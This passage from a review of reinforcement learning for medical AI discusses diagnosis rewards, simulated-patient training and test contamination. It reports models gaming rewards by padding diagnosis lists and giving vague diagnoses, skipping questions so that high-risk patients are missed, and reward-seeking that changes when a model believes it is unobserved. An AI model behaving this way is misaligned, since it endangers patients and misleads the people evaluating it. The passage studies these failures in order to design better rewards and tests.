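A list containing only the right diagnosis scores 1 at either setting of τ, so shortening a list from five diagnoses to the right one raises the score more when τ is 1.5. The model gets a further 0.1 if a judge model rates its tests as able to distinguish the listed diagnoses. The reward has no penalty for requesting tests, and in one published example the model requested 14 named antibody stains.

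The team tested the model on 386 other cases, with three language models marking the answers:

| Model | Right diagnosis on first list | Right final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-seeking 7B | 64.8% | 38.2% |
| Same base model, supervised training only | 49.6% | 30.1% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | 37.7% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | 62.2% | 46.0% |
| QwQ 32B | 63.6% | 48.2% |

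Reinforcement learning clearly improved a model of this size more than supervised training did. HuatuoGPT-o1 performed worst, partly because it often didn't follow the requested format. Baichuan-M2 did much better than Qwen2.5, a general model of the same size, but slightly worse than QwQ, a general reasoning model without special medical training. These results therefore give no evidence that Baichuan-M2's rubrics and simulated patients helped beyond ordinary reasoning training, though pathology is very different from the consultations it was trained on.

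The final accuracies may overstate the model's diagnostic ability, because the program that supplies test results has access to the correct diagnosis. One patient had Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer caused by a herpesvirus called HHV-8. The model requested "FISH, PCR, etc." without naming the gene or virus that these two laboratory techniques should test for. A real laboratory would have asked, but the program reported that both were positive for HHV-8, and the model then made the right diagnosis.

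### Padded and vague diagnoses

Hua and colleagues describe two ways models exploited a reward for naming the right disease. Models added rare diseases to their answers in every case, since one would occasionally be right. They also gave diagnoses vague enough to match many diseases, and the judge accepted them. These tricks affect the medical content of the answers, whereas the reward hacking in Med-RLVR involved their format.

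To fix this, the team gave the judge two extra checks. One looks for diagnoses that contradict the facts, such as testicular cancer in a patient who has ovarian cancer. The other compares each diagnosis with the plausible but wrong alternatives for the case, and rejects it as too vague if it matches most of them. An answer that fails either check gets no credit for its diagnoses and loses 0.3. Only 384 of the 959 training cases came with a list of alternatives, so the vagueness check had little to compare diagnoses against in the other 60%.

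The penalty's effect is unknown because Hua and colleagues did not train a model without it. They did vary the main reward, which gives the clearest evidence of padding. When any list containing the right disease earned a reward of 1, the lists averaged 9.6 diagnoses, close to the maximum of ten, and 31.4% of final diagnoses were right. When the reward depended on position and length, the average fell to 7.4 and final accuracy rose to 38.2%.

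In the Kaposi sarcoma case, the model still gave vague diagnoses despite the penalty. Eight of the ten diagnoses on its first list began with "metastatic", including "metastatic tumor" and "metastatic lipoma", although a lipoma is a benign growth that doesn't spread. Kaposi sarcoma was not on the list. The team chose this single case to illustrate how a vague first answer can lead to a precise second one, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs.

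### Credit for each question

A reward for the final decision in a consultation doesn't show which of the model's questions helped. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, November 2026) compares this reward with one that also gives credit along the way. Murphy and Saenz built three simulated tasks: reviewing a repeat prescription, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and setting the dose of a blood thinner. The model, MedGemma 4B, asks about one finding at a time, and a program answers from the patient's hidden record until the model chooses an action. Because the program defines all the probabilities and values, Murphy and Saenz could calculate the best possible strategy.

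The outcome reward is the value of the chosen action minus 0.03 for each question. For one patient with dangerous abdominal pain, the best strategy is to ask four questions and then choose emergency treatment, which earns 0.83. After training on this reward, the model most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital without emergency treatment, which earned 0.17.

The step-by-step version adds a bonus for information:

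training reward = outcome reward + λ × total reduction in uncertainty

Uncertainty here is the entropy of the probabilities for the patient's hidden condition. With two possible conditions, it is 0.69 when they are equally likely and 0.33 when one has a probability of 90%, so a question that shifts the probabilities from the first case to the second earns a bonus of 0.36 × λ. Murphy and Saenz left the bonus out when they tested the models, so a model could not raise its test score just by asking more questions.

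The table shows results for 60 new patients with chest or abdominal pain. The two reinforcement learning rows are averages over three training runs. "Near-best" means that at least one of 12 attempts came within 0.03 of the best strategy's reward.

| Model | Average score | Moderate-risk cases with a near-best attempt | Score on high-risk cases | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.251 | 26% | 0.160 | 2.5 |
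| Outcome reward only | 0.285 | 38% | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| With credit for information | 0.313 | 67% | 0.157 | 2.1 |

The best strategy asks about 3.9 questions. Training on the outcome alone raised the average score, but the model asked fewer questions and did worse on high-risk patients. Training that gave credit for information did better on every measure, though the model still asked fewer questions than before training. The improvement for the 35 moderate-risk patients is the most convincing, because the high-risk results cover only two patients and the two methods' average scores overlap between runs.

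How many questions the model asks depends on λ. In the blood-thinner task, a useful question reduces uncertainty by about 0.33, so its bonus exceeds the 0.03 penalty for asking only if λ is above roughly 0.09.

| λ | Bonus for a useful question | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.066 | 4.1 |

With λ at 0.1, the trained model asks about as many questions as the best strategy, which asks about 2.8. But the untrained model already asked 2.8 and scored slightly higher on average, so matching the best strategy's number of questions doesn't mean a model is asking the right ones. As Murphy and Saenz acknowledge, a question can reduce uncertainty without affecting what anyone should do.

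The repeat-prescription task is the most worrying of the three. After supervised training, the model asked 2.8 questions on average. Training with the outcome reward cut this to 1.3 and raised the average score from 0.318 to 0.431, but the score on high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032. Giving credit for information hardly helped, as the model asked 1.6 questions and scored 0.043 on high-risk patients. Only seven of the 60 patients were at high risk, so a model could gain more by asking the others fewer questions than it lost by missing danger in these seven. With one training run per method and so few high-risk patients, the exact figures mean little, but the incentive to ask too few questions is real.

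*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a similar effect outside medicine, in a game where a key usually works but a hammer is sometimes better. When models rarely tried the hammer, reinforcement learning cut its already small probability by between a quarter and a half. When they tried both tools often enough, training improved their choices considerably. Similarly, in medicine, advice to rest at home is often adequate, but sometimes calling an ambulance is better.

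Murphy and Saenz also tried to repair a model whose supervised training had included too few emergencies. Giving credit for information raised its average score on 14 high-risk patients from −0.285 to 0.092, but the share of patients with at least one near-best attempt in twelve fell from 100% to 14%. They count the repair as a failure, which seems too harsh because a patient gets only one consultation, and the average consultation improved. The new average was still far below the 0.83 that the best strategy earned on the patient with abdominal pain.

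These results come from one small model and invented patients, and no clinician has validated the values the program gives to each action. The experiments are good evidence of how a reward can go wrong, but not of how often it does in commercial training.

### More varied training

Combining exam questions, rubrics and simulated patients may not be enough to stop a model from learning tricks that earn reward, although a trick that works in one task might fail in the others. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why a trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as working out what the grader rewards.

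The basic mechanism resembles natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies an equation from evolutionary biology to post-training. Under this equation, a trait spreads if outputs that have it tend to earn more reward, even if the reward formula doesn't include the trait. In a toy model, a trait that merely accompanied good actions became more common, while a trait that no output displayed could not change. Long answers could spread in this way even if the rubric doesn't mention length.

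Padding a list of diagnoses can raise a model's score only in tasks that ask for a list, but guessing what the grader will reward can raise it in any task. As the variety of tasks grows, the model gets less practice at each task-specific trick, and the general strategy gains by comparison. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis using a simpler toy model.

If this holds for medical training, mixing rewards might remove the crude tricks but leave a model that asks about pregnancy because it expects a rubric to require the question. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking, since a reward-seeking model may avoid a shortcut it expects a grader to catch. The same model might stop asking about pregnancy if it believed nobody was grading the conversation.

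The evidence that ordinary training produces such models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking increased during the training of OpenAI's o3. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect. The models differ in too many ways for either result to refute the other, and neither experiment involved medicine.

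### Tests to keep out of training

Once developers train a model on a test or something very similar, a high score mainly shows that the training worked. For each kind of training, the table suggests which tests no longer provide good evidence and what could still serve as evidence.

| Training rewards | Weaker evidence afterwards | Evidence to keep separate |
|---|---|---|
| The right letter on exam questions | Other exam benchmarks | Open answers and consultations |
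| Marks against a rubric | Other rubric benchmarks, including HealthBench | Clinicians' ratings of harm and omissions |
| Success with simulated patients | Other simulated consultations | Consultations with actors and trials with users |
| The right diagnosis in published cases | Other collections of published cases | New patients from clinics |

ConRub-Med's HealthBench-Hard score shows that training on one set of rubrics carries over to another, much as AlphaMed's gains carried over to new exams. But the score is weak evidence about patients, because a language model marked answers against a rubric in both training and testing. Training with simulated patients requires particular caution, since simulated users predicted real ones poorly in Bean's trial, and a model could learn habits that suit only the simulation.

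Developers can inflate a model's test score without training on the test questions if they use the test to choose between versions of the model. Murphy and Saenz tried a third method, which trained asking and deciding separately. They reported the version from step 40 of training because it did best on their test patients, with a high-risk score of 0.248. By step 60, the score had fallen to 0.158. The model had never trained on those patients, but using them to choose the best version made the method look better than it was. Murphy and Saenz acknowledge this, and plan to choose versions on one set of patients and reserve another for the final test.

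That final set also needs many more emergencies than theirs had. By the rule of three, a model would have to handle 300 emergencies without a miss to rule out a miss rate above 1%. Developers will reasonably want to train on emergencies too. They can do so without invalidating the evidence if they train on cases from some hospitals and leave cases from other hospitals to outside testers, who would release the results but not the cases.
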